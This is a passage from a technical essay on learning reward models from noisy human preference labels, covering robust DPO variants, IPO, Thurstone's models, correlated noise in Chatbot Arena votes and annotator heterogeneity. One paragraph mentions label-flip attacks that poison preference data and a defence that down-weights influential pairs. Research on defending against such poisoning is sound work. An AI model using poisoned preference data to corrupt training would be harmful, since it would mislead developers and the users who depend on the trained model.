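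Later work usually describes the errors as flips, which reverse the annotator's real preference with probability ε. The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, make such errors. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives the resulting choice probability as (1 − ε)σ(g) + εσ(−g). This is the lapse formula with ε equal to λ/2, because a random answer reverses the preference half the time.

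A loss can account for flips in several ways. Let g now be the gap in favour of the response the annotator chose, and let L(g) = −log σ(g) be the ordinary loss.

Lapse loss: −log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(g))

Label smoothing: (1 − ε)L(g) + εL(−g)

Robust DPO (rDPO): ((1 − ε)L(g) − εL(−g)) / (1 − 2ε)

Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a small chance of being flipped. Eric Mitchell proposed it for DPO in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO). Chowdhury and colleagues designed rDPO so that its loss, averaged over random flips, equals the ordinary loss on clean labels.

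With 5% flips and plenty of labels on each pair, the losses give these gaps:

| True gap | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Lapse loss or rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.44 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 2.10 | 4 |
| 6 | 2.90 | 2.23 | 6 |

Label smoothing makes the shrinkage worse, because the data already contain 5% flipped labels and smoothing in effect adds another 5%. Chowdhury and colleagues call both smoothing and the lapse loss biased, since neither equals the clean loss on average. This bias doesn't matter much for the lapse loss, because with enough data and the right flip rate its minimum is still at the true gap.

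rDPO and the lapse loss recover the same gaps from large samples, but they treat a single wrong label differently. When 5% of labels are flipped, the pull of a wrong label on an obvious pair approaches 1.06 under rDPO and 0.95 under smoothing, but zero under the lapse loss. rDPO relies on the other labels to cancel the effect of wrong ones on average, rather than ignoring suspicious labels.

### Do these losses help?

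Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, after flipping 40% of the labels. Another model scored the reviews from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO reached 0.88. Smoothing the labels (cDPO) lowered the score to 0.83, while rDPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Smoothing helped when they trained a separate reward model instead, where the ordinary loss led to a score of 0.78, smoothing to 0.87 and the rDPO correction to 0.94.

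Flipping 40% of labels is the same as having annotators guess on 80% of pairs, so this is a severe test. Chowdhury and colleagues also used the original HH-RLHF labels, assuming that 10% were flipped. Starting from Llama 2, DPO improved the win rate by 45.8%, cDPO by 39.2% and rDPO by 51.2%. This is better evidence that the correction can help on real data, although it doesn't show that 10% of the labels were flipped.

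Other tests also favour noise-robust losses mainly when there is a lot of noise:

- *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on the pair. Ordinary DPO deteriorated fastest, cDPO and rDPO held up moderately well, and a method that learned which pairs were likely to be flipped did best.
- *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its method generally did worse than the alternatives when noise was low and better when noise was high, with an AI judge comparing the outputs.
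- *GRAM* (2025) found a small benefit from ordinary label smoothing in a reward model, whose accuracy rose from 68.4% to 69.1% on one measure and from 82.1% to 82.5% on another. A modified form of smoothing raised it to 70.6% and 83.6%.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) tests losses that need no estimate of the flip rate. One is σ(−g), the model's probability for the response that the annotator rejected. Since σ(−g) and σ(g) add to 1, random flips only rescale the average loss and add a constant, so the same scores remain best. In a task where models learned which of two handwritten digits was larger, this loss and a similar one were clearly more accurate than the logistic loss when 30% or 40% of labels were flipped. Accuracy here only measures whether the model ranks the pair correctly. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the σ(−g) loss keeps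 falling as A's score lead grows, so it can recover the winner but not the size of the gap.

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate reliability for each annotator. It alternates between estimating the chance that each label is correct and retraining the model with those chances as weights. If an annotator is 95% reliable and picks a response that the model scores 4 lower than the other, the method gives that label a 26% chance of being correct. At a gap of 6, the chance falls to 4.5%. The resulting pull is exactly the same as under the lapse loss. Across four training methods and two language models, RE-PO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7.0 percentage points.

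Some labelling errors are deliberate. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier robust losses mostly address random noise, whereas an attacker would choose the flips that do the most damage. It proposes removing or down-weighting the pairs whose flips would have the greatest effect.

### How often do annotators lapse?

*ROPO* (2024) cites findings that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says flip rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation. A flip rate of 20% would mean annotators guess on 40% of pairs. Wichmann and Hill's limit for a satisfactory observer is 6% misses, which corresponds to guessing on 12% of trials.

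Much of what people count as noise is probably ordinary uncertainty about close pairs. At a gap of one JND, a quarter of labels favour the worse response even if nobody lapses. Treating those labels as flips would count the same errors twice, because the logistic curve already allows for them. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse mislabelling and uncertainty as separate kinds of noise.

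The agreement rates given earlier set a rough upper limit on flips. If flips explained all the disagreement, InstructGPT's labellers would have a flip rate of about 16%, and the researchers who compared summaries would have a rate of about 11% on the easiest pairs. The real rates are probably much lower, because some of the disagreement must come from close pairs and differences in taste.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) argues that annotators make more errors when one response is only slightly better, since it is fairly clear when one is much better. Both the logistic curve and the lapse model predict this, but errors on obvious pairs almost disappear under the logistic curve and settle at a fixed rate under the lapse model. The difference matters for the loss that *HelpSteer2-Preference* recommends, which gives triple weight to strong preferences. If an annotator marks a strong preference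 for the wrong response and the model scores the better one 3 points higher, the loss is 9.1 instead of the unweighted 3.0.

### Labels that never disagree

Lapses make large gaps look too small, but unanimous labels can make gaps look far too large, because the logistic gap that fits them best is infinite. Even if only 80% of annotators would choose A, all three labels on a pair will be for A by chance about half the time. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair is unanimous.

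Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explain why this is a problem for DPO. DPO penalizes drift from the starting model with weight β, and the best policy multiplies that model's odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). If the gap is infinite, B's probability falls to zero whatever β is, so the penalty stops working. They argue that a separate reward model often avoids this because it doesn't fit its labels perfectly. Christiano and colleagues, for example, regularized their reward model to keep its loss on new comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times its training loss.

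Among the losses for noisy labels, label smoothing solves this problem, because with ε at 5% the best gap for a unanimous pair is 2.94. This may be why smoothing sometimes helps even though it shrinks gaps that lapses have already shrunk. The lapse loss doesn't solve the problem, since it still falls slightly as the gap grows. rDPO makes it worse. At a 5% flip rate, rDPO keeps pushing the scores apart with a strength of at least 0.056 even when the model already agrees with the label, and the loss falls without limit. At a gap of 6, this push is more than 20 times as strong as under the ordinary loss.

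Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose replacing the log-odds with the choice probability itself, which can't exceed 1. They call the method identity preference optimisation (IPO), after the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged. If gap means the reward gap as DPO defines it, IPO minimises

(gap − 1/2)²

for each label, where the gap is in favour of the chosen response. If a share s of annotators choose A over B, the average loss on that pair is s(gap − 1/2)² + (1 − s)(gap + 1/2)², which is lowest when the gap is s − 1/2. A share of 75% gives a gap of 0.25, 99% gives 0.49 and 100% gives 0.50. The logistic gaps are 1.1, 4.6 and infinity.

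In the simplest example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, a model starts out equally likely to give response A or response B, and everyone prefers A. After training with DPO, the model always gives A, whatever the penalty. With IPO, it gives A 62% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 0.1, so a stronger penalty again keeps the model closer to where it started. The results were similar with three responses and one label per pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small examples like these and left language models to later work.

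IPO's fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can fit the IPO loss perfectly and still rank the worse response higher, if it favoured that response strongly enough before IPO training. With β at 0.1, this happens when the starting model gives the worse response more than 148 times the probability of the better one.

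IPO does not protect against wrong labels either. Fujisawa and colleagues proved that a flipped pair can have unlimited influence under its squared loss, and in Chowdhury and colleagues' test with 40% of labels flipped, IPO scored 0.82, below ordinary DPO. IPO also compresses large differences. It gives a response that wins 99.9% of the time a gap only 0.1 larger than one that wins 90% of the time, whereas the logistic curve makes the gap 4.7 larger.

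## Do equal choice rates mean equal differences in quality?

The Bradley-Terry model converts a 75% share of the votes into a quality gap of 1.1 for any pair of responses. That is correct only if every pair is equally noisy to judge. An unusually ambiguous response makes judgments noisier, so a large gap may produce no bigger a majority than a small gap does in other pairs. Judgments are less noisy when two responses are nearly identical, and even a small gap may then produce a large majority. Votes on chatbots show this effect of similarity, though it is modest and may partly come from mixing votes on different prompts.

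### Ambiguous items

Early scales for grading handwriting and children's drawings relied on the principle that differences people notice equally often are equal. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, showed that this is true only if all the items are equally ambiguous.

Suppose judges agree fairly well about handwriting sample A, less well about B and least about C, so that the discriminal dispersions are 1, 1.5 and 2.25. B is 1 better than A, and C is 1.5 better than B. With uncorrelated noise, Thurstone's law gives these shares:

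| Pair | Gap | Standard deviation of the difference | Share for the better sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | 1.0 | 1.80 | 71.0% |
| C and B | 1.5 | 2.70 | 71.0% |
| C and A | 2.5 | 2.46 | 84.5% |

C's lead over B is 50% larger than B's lead over A, but the noise is also 50% larger, so judges choose C over B as often as they choose B over A, 71% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these two shares would put both gaps at 0.90 in log-odds.

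The third pair, C and A, barely reveals the mistake. Adding the log-odds for the first two pairs predicts that C beats A 85.8% of the time, which is only 1.3 points too high. Even if a researcher knew the first two shares exactly, they would need more than 6,000 votes on C and A to have an 80% chance of detecting the error.

Thurstone also considered the reverse case, where equal gaps produce different shares. Suppose B and C are equally good and both are 2 units better than A, but C has a dispersion of 3 while A and B have dispersions of 1. B beats A 92% of the time and C beats A only 74% of the time, although B and C each win half the votes against each other. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, a Bradley-Terry model scores B 0.29 higher than C. If A were instead 2 units better than both, the model would score C 0.29 higher than B. Ambiguity pulls every share towards 50%, so it lowers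 a response's score when annotators mostly compare it with worse responses and raises it when they mostly compare it with better ones.

Thurstone thought it was probably safe to assume equal ambiguity for lifted weights, because the brass cylinders all look alike. He thought the assumption was "hardly likely" to hold for English compositions, which chatbot answers resemble much more than they resemble the weights.

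A few years later, Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* estimated dispersions from real choices. He asked 250 pupils at a Chicago high school which of two nationalities or ethnic groups they would rather associate with, for all 78 pairs of 13 groups. When he assumed equal dispersions, the predicted shares were wrong by 3.6 percentage points on average. Giving each group its own dispersion reduced the error to 2.5 points. The second model has 12 more numbers to fit, but the extra numbers alone would probably reduce the error by only about a tenth. With 250 pupils, sampling error would account for about 2 points, so unequal dispersions explained most of the error beyond that. The pupils' attitudes varied most towards Jews, and the equal-dispersion model's largest errors were on pairs that included them.

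### Similar items share their noise

Noise can also differ between pairs because the errors in judging the two items may be correlated. For example, an annotator might compare two drafts of the same answer, one of which fixes a small mistake. If the annotator dislikes long answers that day, they will think less of both drafts, and if they like the tone, they will think more of both. These reactions cancel out in the comparison, which makes the corrected mistake easier to notice.

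If both dispersions are 1 and the correlation is r, the perceived difference has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)). An option that is better by 0.3 then wins 58% of votes when r is 0, but 75% when r is 0.9. Yellott showed that this causes no problem if the correlation is the same for every pair. But equal choice rates can reflect unequal differences in quality when some pairs are more alike, and so more correlated, than others.

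Economists and psychologists have a general model for this. In the form that He and Natenzon (2023) give, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B))

where u is an item's value, F is an increasing curve, and d is a distance that measures how different the two items are. Thurstone's model with correlated noise is a special case. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) bases the distance on the items' features, so that for a given difference in value, people find two options easier to compare when their features are more similar. The comparison is easiest when one option is at least as good in every respect, because there is nothing to trade off.

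Pairwise votes alone can't reveal these correlations. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues proved in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) that with three or more items, infinitely many combinations of scores and correlations produce the same pairwise shares. In the simplest case, all the items are equally good, and every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are.

Choices among three items contain the missing information. Suppose A, B and C are equally good, and A and B are almost identical. If people pick the best of the three, C wins about half the time, and A and B share the other half. If their noise were independent, each would win a third of the time. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that best-of-three choices are enough to recover both the scores and the correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero and unit. Rankings of several answers, like those InstructGPT's contractors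 made, also contain this information, but splitting them into separate pairs discards it.

### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

Developers often release several versions and sizes of largely the same chatbot. If the members of such a family share their noise, votes between them should be more one-sided than their scores imply. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 chatbots, cast between April 2023 and August 2024.

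They gave each chatbot a Bradley-Terry score and multiplied the gap by a number k that depends on how the two chatbots are related:

log-odds of A over B = k × (score of A − score of B)

For unrelated chatbots, k is 1. Tying k to family relationships that were known before anyone looked at the votes avoids the problem that pairwise votes can't reveal arbitrary correlations. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes, Bakshi and colleagues had 1.14 million votes and these estimates:

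| Relation | Pairs | Multiplier k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from the same lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

Votes between two chatbots are more lopsided when the chatbots are more closely related. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted 55% to 57% and a predicted 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, whereas their results against other chatbots imply 60.3%.

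In Thurstone's model, a multiplier of k corresponds to a noise correlation of 1 − 1/k² if unrelated chatbots have uncorrelated noise. That gives 0.47 for versions, 0.37 for sizes and 0.20 for models from the same lab. Unrelated chatbots probably share some noise too, which would make the true correlations higher.

In a second check, which did not fit any multipliers, Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds of each pair's direct votes with the log-odds implied by the two chatbots' results against shared opponents. If log-odds add, a line through the points has a slope of 1. The slope was 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes, 1.10 for models from the same lab and 0.99 for unrelated chatbots. The last figure is good evidence for the logistic curve, because unrelated chatbots supplied about 89% of the votes and the curve's central prediction held almost perfectly for them. But a normal curve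 would probably have done nearly as well, since the two curves make similar predictions along a chain of moderate gaps.

### More ties and more decisive votes

Voters also called ties more often between related chatbots, at 44% for versions and 43% for sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated pairs. A tie threshold predicts both the extra ties and the more one-sided decisive votes for these related pairs. When two chatbots share most of their noise, the perceived difference varies less, so it falls below the threshold more often and points the wrong way less often.

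Glenn and David's model shows that the sizes are about right. If the threshold is set so that 35% of votes between equal, unrelated chatbots are ties, reducing the noise by 21% multiplies the log-odds of decisive votes by 1.37 at small gaps and raises the tie rate to 43%. This calculation is rough because real pairs are not exactly equal. Bakshi and colleagues used Davidson's model, which treats the tie rate and decisiveness as separate quantities, and left a proper fit of a model like Glenn and David's to later work.

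### How robust is the effect?

Every multiplier stays above 1 in these checks. Counting ties as half wins gives the lowest estimates, while dropping each model's first four weeks gives the highest ones for versions and for models from the same lab:

| Check | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties included, using Davidson's model | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
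| Ties counted as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Only pairs with 200 or more votes | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| Only prompts in English | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Separate scores for each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| First four weeks of each model dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Same mix of prompts as unrelated pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

The timing checks matter because Chatbot Arena shows new chatbots especially often, frequently against their predecessors. If launches caused the effect, it should also appear between unrelated chatbots launched within two weeks of each other, but the multiplier for those pairs was 0.99, which is almost no effect.

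A smaller set of votes from 2025, on 53 newer chatbots, gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together these differ significantly from 1, but each is highly uncertain. These votes came with the chatbots' answers, so Bakshi and colleagues could measure how similar the answers were. Similar wording predicted decisive votes so well that family labels added almost nothing. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor. In a 2024 set of votes that also included answers, formatting was the best single predictor, but family labels still improved predictions.

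Correcting for the effect makes little difference to the leaderboard. The rank correlation between the old and corrected scores is 0.9999, and no two versions or sizes swap places. The largest change is 8 points on the leaderboard's Elo scale, enough to raise a chatbot's chance of winning an even match from 50% to 51%.

It matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. On votes that the model had not seen, ordinary Bradley-Terry scores put the log-odds between related chatbots about 9% too close to even, and the multipliers reduced this error to about 4%. But when Bakshi and colleagues applied multipliers learned on older chatbots to new releases, the multipliers tended to overcorrect, and the researchers could not establish that they improved the predicted odds. The simplest solution is to compare the two versions directly. In the researchers' simulations,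 about 260 decisive votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Using votes against other chatbots left a bias of about 2.5 points, however many votes were used.

Estimating the correlations from votes alone works less well. Ameli and colleagues did this for Chatbot Arena by fitting a covariance between chatbots without information about their families. Bakshi and colleagues found that this approach barely improved predictions on average and made them worse for chatbot pairs missing from the training data.

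### Close or hidden?

Correlated noise makes some small gaps in quality easy to see, but limited attention can make large ones hard to see. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes two possible reasons for a nearly even vote: the responses are close in quality, or an important difference is hidden. A fluent answer with a subtle factual error could win half the votes against a correct one because few annotators check the facts.

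In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are

log-odds = η + β × gap

The gap here is the difference in quality an annotator would see after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β measures how much of that gap affects the vote, and η is a default that favours one response for other reasons, such as its position or format. If η is zero, a gap of 0.2 with a β of 1 and a gap of 4 with a β of 0.05 both give the better response 55% of the votes. A Bradley-Terry reward model would assign the same small gap to both pairs.

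More votes can't separate β from the gap, because votes determine only their product. Xing proved that if η is zero, any set of latent scores that agrees with the majority on every pair can reproduce the shares exactly, given suitable attention multipliers. If η can also vary from pair to pair, any set of scores can reproduce them. A larger reward model can't separate β from the gap either, since it is trained on the same votes.

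Low attention also makes votes less informative when β is known. For small gaps, the number of votes needed to tell which response is better is proportional to 1/β², so cutting attention to a tenth multiplies the required votes by a hundred. If β is zero, no number of votes is enough. This resembles the threshold account of near-equal responses, except that a hidden gap can be large. Helping annotators check the facts would raise β, and Xing suggests that response times could help separate pairs that are close in quality from pairs whose gap is hidden.

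### A ranking that contradicts a correct majority

If attention varies between pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit can rank responses in the wrong order even when the majority is right about each pair. In Xing's example, A, B and C have latent scores of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators easily see that B is better than C, but most of A's advantages are hard to notice. With moderately strong preferences, the example gives these shares:

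| Pair | True gap | Attention β | Log-odds | Share for the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

A beats both B and C. But with the same number of votes on each pair and C's score fixed at zero, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, so the model ranks B first.

When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their total wins. A wins 60% of its votes overall. B loses to A but wins 64% of its votes overall because it beats C so heavily. Training a policy on these scores would favour B over A, although most annotators prefer A.

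The example also shows how to detect such a problem. If log-odds add, they must sum to zero around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. Here they sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4, or 2.0. Xing uses "cyclic part" for the part of the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce. It can be large even if the majority preferences don't form a cycle.

Xing measured the cyclic part in an earlier set of Chatbot Arena votes. Xing dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. Sampling noise would produce some cyclic part even if Bradley-Terry were true, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from the fitted model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these datasets and reached 4.2% in about 0.8% of them. Counting ties as half wins on the same pairs weakened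 the evidence, raising the p-value from about 0.008 to 0.06.

This is strong evidence that one score per chatbot does not describe the votes exactly, but the error is small. The best Bradley-Terry fit loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, when a single vote can carry at most 1 bit. For nearly even pairs, this corresponds to a typical error of 3.4 percentage points in the predicted vote shares. Part of this loss is sampling noise, and Xing's rough correction for it reduces the loss to 0.0013 bits, or about 2 points.

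### Do near-copies contradict the attention account?

Bakshi and colleagues argue that their results count against limited attention as an explanation of the Arena votes. If limited attention made it hard for voters to tell two near-copies apart, their votes would be closer to even than the scores imply, but the decisive votes are further from even.

Voters who miss a difference may call a tie, so dropping ties could leave only the votes of those who noticed it and hide some of the effect of attention. But when Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half wins, the multipliers were still 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Comparisons between near-copies therefore still seem more decisive overall, though by less than when ties are dropped.

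Both papers multiply the gap by a number that depends on the pair, so their conflict is about which pairs are hard to compare. If two answers share most of their text, an annotator has fewer differences to examine, so β might be higher for near-copies than for unrelated answers. This version of the attention account would predict the same pattern as *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*. The Arena votes count against the simpler idea that similar answers are harder to judge, but they would not count against this version.

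The results for near-copies also do not rule out hidden differences in other pairs. Bakshi and colleagues found that answers of very different lengths received less decisive votes than their scores implied, which could mean that they are harder to compare. A subtle error in an otherwise excellent answer could stay hidden even when the alternative is almost identical. To test this directly, researchers would need pairs for which they know the size of the quality gap as well as the votes, for instance because they deliberately added an error to one answer.

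### From pooled votes to a single prompt

Chatbot Arena compares chatbots across many prompts and voters, whereas a reward model scores a particular response to a particular prompt. Pooling votes across prompts and voters can make log-odds fail to add, even if they add for each prompt and voter separately.

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, discusses an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Bradley-Terry would require the last share to be above 84%. The shares could arise because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but people who always choose consistently could also produce them if about 39% like fruit snacks best and most of the others prefer KitKat to M&M's. In both experiments that Si re-examined, differences between people were enough to explain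 why the pooled choices broke the rule.

Differences between prompts can create the same illusion. Suppose two versions of a chatbot are good at coding and bad at poetry, and half the votes are on coding prompts and half on poetry prompts. The new version always scores 0.5 higher than the old one. Their average score is 1 above an unrelated rival's on coding prompts and 1 below it on poetry prompts. Bradley-Terry holds exactly for each type of prompt, so the new version beats the old one 62.2% of the time. Against the rival, the new version wins 54.9% of all votes and the old version wins 45.1%. Adding the log-odds of the new version beating the rival to those of the rival beating the old version predicts that the new version beats the old one only 59.7% of the time. The pooled votes therefore imply a multiplier of 1.27 on the log-odds, even though the example has no correlated noise or attention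 effects.

Bakshi and colleagues found signs of this in the Arena votes, where related chatbots tended to do well and badly on the same topics. However, scoring each chatbot separately on each of 20 topics did not remove the effect. In the 2025 votes, the multipliers rose slightly, to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24. Twenty topics are a crude division, and prompts within one topic can still favour different families. Arena prompts usually receive only one vote each, so the votes cannot show what happens on a single prompt.

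Bakshi and colleagues looked within prompts by having four language models judge answers to 200 Arena prompts. Each judge picked the best of three answers, and the study tested whether adding a near-copy of one answer would take votes mainly from the answer it copied. With choices pooled over prompts, replacing an unrelated third answer of similar strength with a near-copy raised the log-odds of the uncopied answer over the copied one by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), enough to turn an even split into 52.5% for the uncopied answer. Within prompts, the increase averaged only 0.03 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.09), though two of the four judges showed a clear effect. Some of the pooled effect therefore probably comes from differences between prompts.

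Human ratings leave the same ambiguity. In PRISM, a dataset in which people rated several answers on one screen, the ratings of two versions of a model correlated at 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. The higher correlation could come from shared noise or from both versions giving good answers to the same prompts.

The question matters for reward models because their training data often include pairs of responses sampled from the same model, which are likely to be near-copies. If votes on such pairs are unusually decisive, a Bradley-Terry reward model will exaggerate the gaps between them. Bakshi and colleagues tested for this in more than 177,000 human comparisons of summaries, using a model that scored each summary individually. Pairs from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.24. But the estimate fell to 1.02 in the training data alone, and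 votes became less decisive as the summaries grew more similar, the opposite of the pattern in Chatbot Arena. They judged the test inconclusive.

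## What happens when judgments from different annotators are pooled?

Reward models usually learn from many annotators' labels as if one person had given them all. If the annotators differ in precision, the pooled psychometric curve flattens at large gaps between responses and may not describe any of them. If the annotators want different things, their votes can split evenly even though each has a clear preference, and a Bradley-Terry model treats the two responses as equally good. Researchers can distinguish such a split from real indifference by asking the same people twice, but not from one label per person.

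### A curve that fits nobody

Suppose everyone agrees about how good each response is, but some annotators judge more precisely than others. Each annotator's log-odds are then the gap multiplied by a personal slope. Let half the annotators have a slope of 0.45, which means a JND of 2.4, and the other half a slope of 2.70, which means a JND of 0.41. (Slopes in one perceptual task covered a similar sixfold range.)

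| Gap | Slope 0.45 | Slope 2.70 | Pooled share | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.1% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 1.23 |
| 2 | 71.1% | 99.6% | 85.3% | 1.76 |
| 3 | 79.4% | 99.97% | 89.7% | 2.16 |
| 6 | 93.7% | almost 100% | 96.9% | 3.43 |

Increasing the gap from 1 to 3 triples every annotator's log-odds but raises the pooled log-odds only from 1.23 to 2.16. The precise annotators are nearly unanimous at a gap of 2, so almost all the change beyond that comes from the imprecise half.

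The log-odds of pooled choices therefore don't add along a chain of comparisons. If four responses are each 1 better than the next, adding the log-odds of the three neighbouring pairs predicts that the best beats the worst 97.6% of the time, but the pooled share is 89.7%. A single curve with a lapse rate of about 20% would fit the shares at gaps of 1 and 3 perfectly, although none of these annotators lapse. At a gap of 6, however, lapses would cap the share at 90%, while the pooled annotators reach 97%.

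Pooling also flattens the curve when people are equally precise but their curves are in different places. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* gives an example with five people solving problems of varying difficulty. Their error rates rise equally steeply but start rising at different difficulties. Averaging their error rates at each difficulty produces a much shallower curve than any individual's. The right steepness can be recovered by instead averaging the difficulties at which they reach each error rate, but this needs a known horizontal axis, which chatbot responses lack.

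The article recommends hierarchical models, which jointly estimate each person's curve and the variation between people. *Characterizing Human Perception of Speed Differences in Walking*, a recent example, fitted a logistic curve to each participant's data and then a mixed model to the data from all participants.

Averaging can also make a wrong model fit well. According to *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling*, two standard models of similarity and confusion often fit averaged data extremely well even when they fit none of the individuals. Similarly, the logistic curve fits Chatbot Arena votes between unrelated chatbots well, but this is evidence about the population of voters and only weak evidence about how any one voter chooses.

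### Strong preferences that cancel out

Suppose the annotators are equally precise but have different tastes. Half of them think a long, thorough answer is 2 units better than a short one, and the other half think it is 2 units worse. Each annotator picks their own favourite 88% of the time, but the pooled vote is 50–50. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled votes gives the two answers the same reward, just as it would if nobody could see any difference in quality.

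In Case II, Thurstone treated a group as one observer, except when the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices". He was also less confident about doing this for judgments of handwriting or English compositions than for judgments of lifted weights.

The pooled vote depends on how the disagreement between people is distributed, as well as on its size. Suppose each person's noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the gap between A and B varies from person to person with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If the gaps are normally distributed, A wins 67% of the pooled vote, and the disagreement acts like extra noise. If instead half the people have a gap of 3 and the other half a gap of −1, the mean and standard deviation are the same, but A wins only 58%.

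Pooling votes can also overrule the most expert annotators. In *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine two answers to a coding question: A is correct but terse, and B is polished but has a fatal bug. An expert scores A 0.5 above B, while two generalists each score B 1.75 above A. If each judge casts the same number of votes, A gets 31% of them, and collecting more votes only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

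### A slope for each annotator

One remedy is to estimate each annotator's precision along with the scores. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *am-ELO* for 42 Chatbot Arena voters who each cast at least 50 votes. They modelled the log-odds of each vote as the gap between the two chatbots' scores multiplied by the voter's slope, which represents that voter's precision.

The slopes improved predictions only slightly. The area under the curve, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen win as likelier than a randomly chosen loss, rose from 0.750 to 0.758. This could mean that voters are about equally precise, but there was also little data per voter. Voters averaged 103 votes each, which, if a typical gap is about 1, is only enough to place a slope of 1 somewhere between 0.6 and 1.4.

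When the researchers corrupted some voters' answers, the method gave nearly all of those voters negative slopes, so it is good at finding people who vote backwards. But a sincere voter with unusual tastes could also get a negative slope.

A low slope is a different kind of unreliability from a habit of reversing answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) lists reversal as the other common model of unreliability. As with lapses, the difference shows on obvious pairs. An annotator with a slope of 0.45 picks the worse response 21% of the time at a gap of 3 and 6% at a gap of 6. An annotator with a slope of 1 who reverses a fifth of their answers picks it 23% of the time at a gap of 3 and 20% at a gap of 6.

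Yu and colleagues tested whether slopes are enough. Their model adds a second term for each judge:

log-odds = slope × consensus gap + the judge's own leaning between the two items

The leanings follow a few shared patterns, such as a taste for polish, so the model does not have to learn every judge's opinion of every item separately. They compared it with a pooled Bradley-Terry model and with the slope-only method from *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026). These are the shares of held-out votes that each model predicted correctly:

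| Dataset | Pooled | Slopes only | Slopes and leanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| MT-Bench | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| The slope-only method's own data | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Slopes alone added almost nothing, but leanings helped a lot on three of the four datasets. This suggests that the judges differed more in what they liked (their leanings) than in how precisely they judged (their slopes). However, at least one of the Chatbot Arena judges was a language model, so human annotators may differ in other ways.

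### How much does precision vary between people?

Direct evidence on people is limited. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports aesthetic comparisons in which the correlation between an annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92. Some annotators never called a tie, while one did so on 25.7% of pairs. An annotator with a low correlation could be imprecise or just have different taste.

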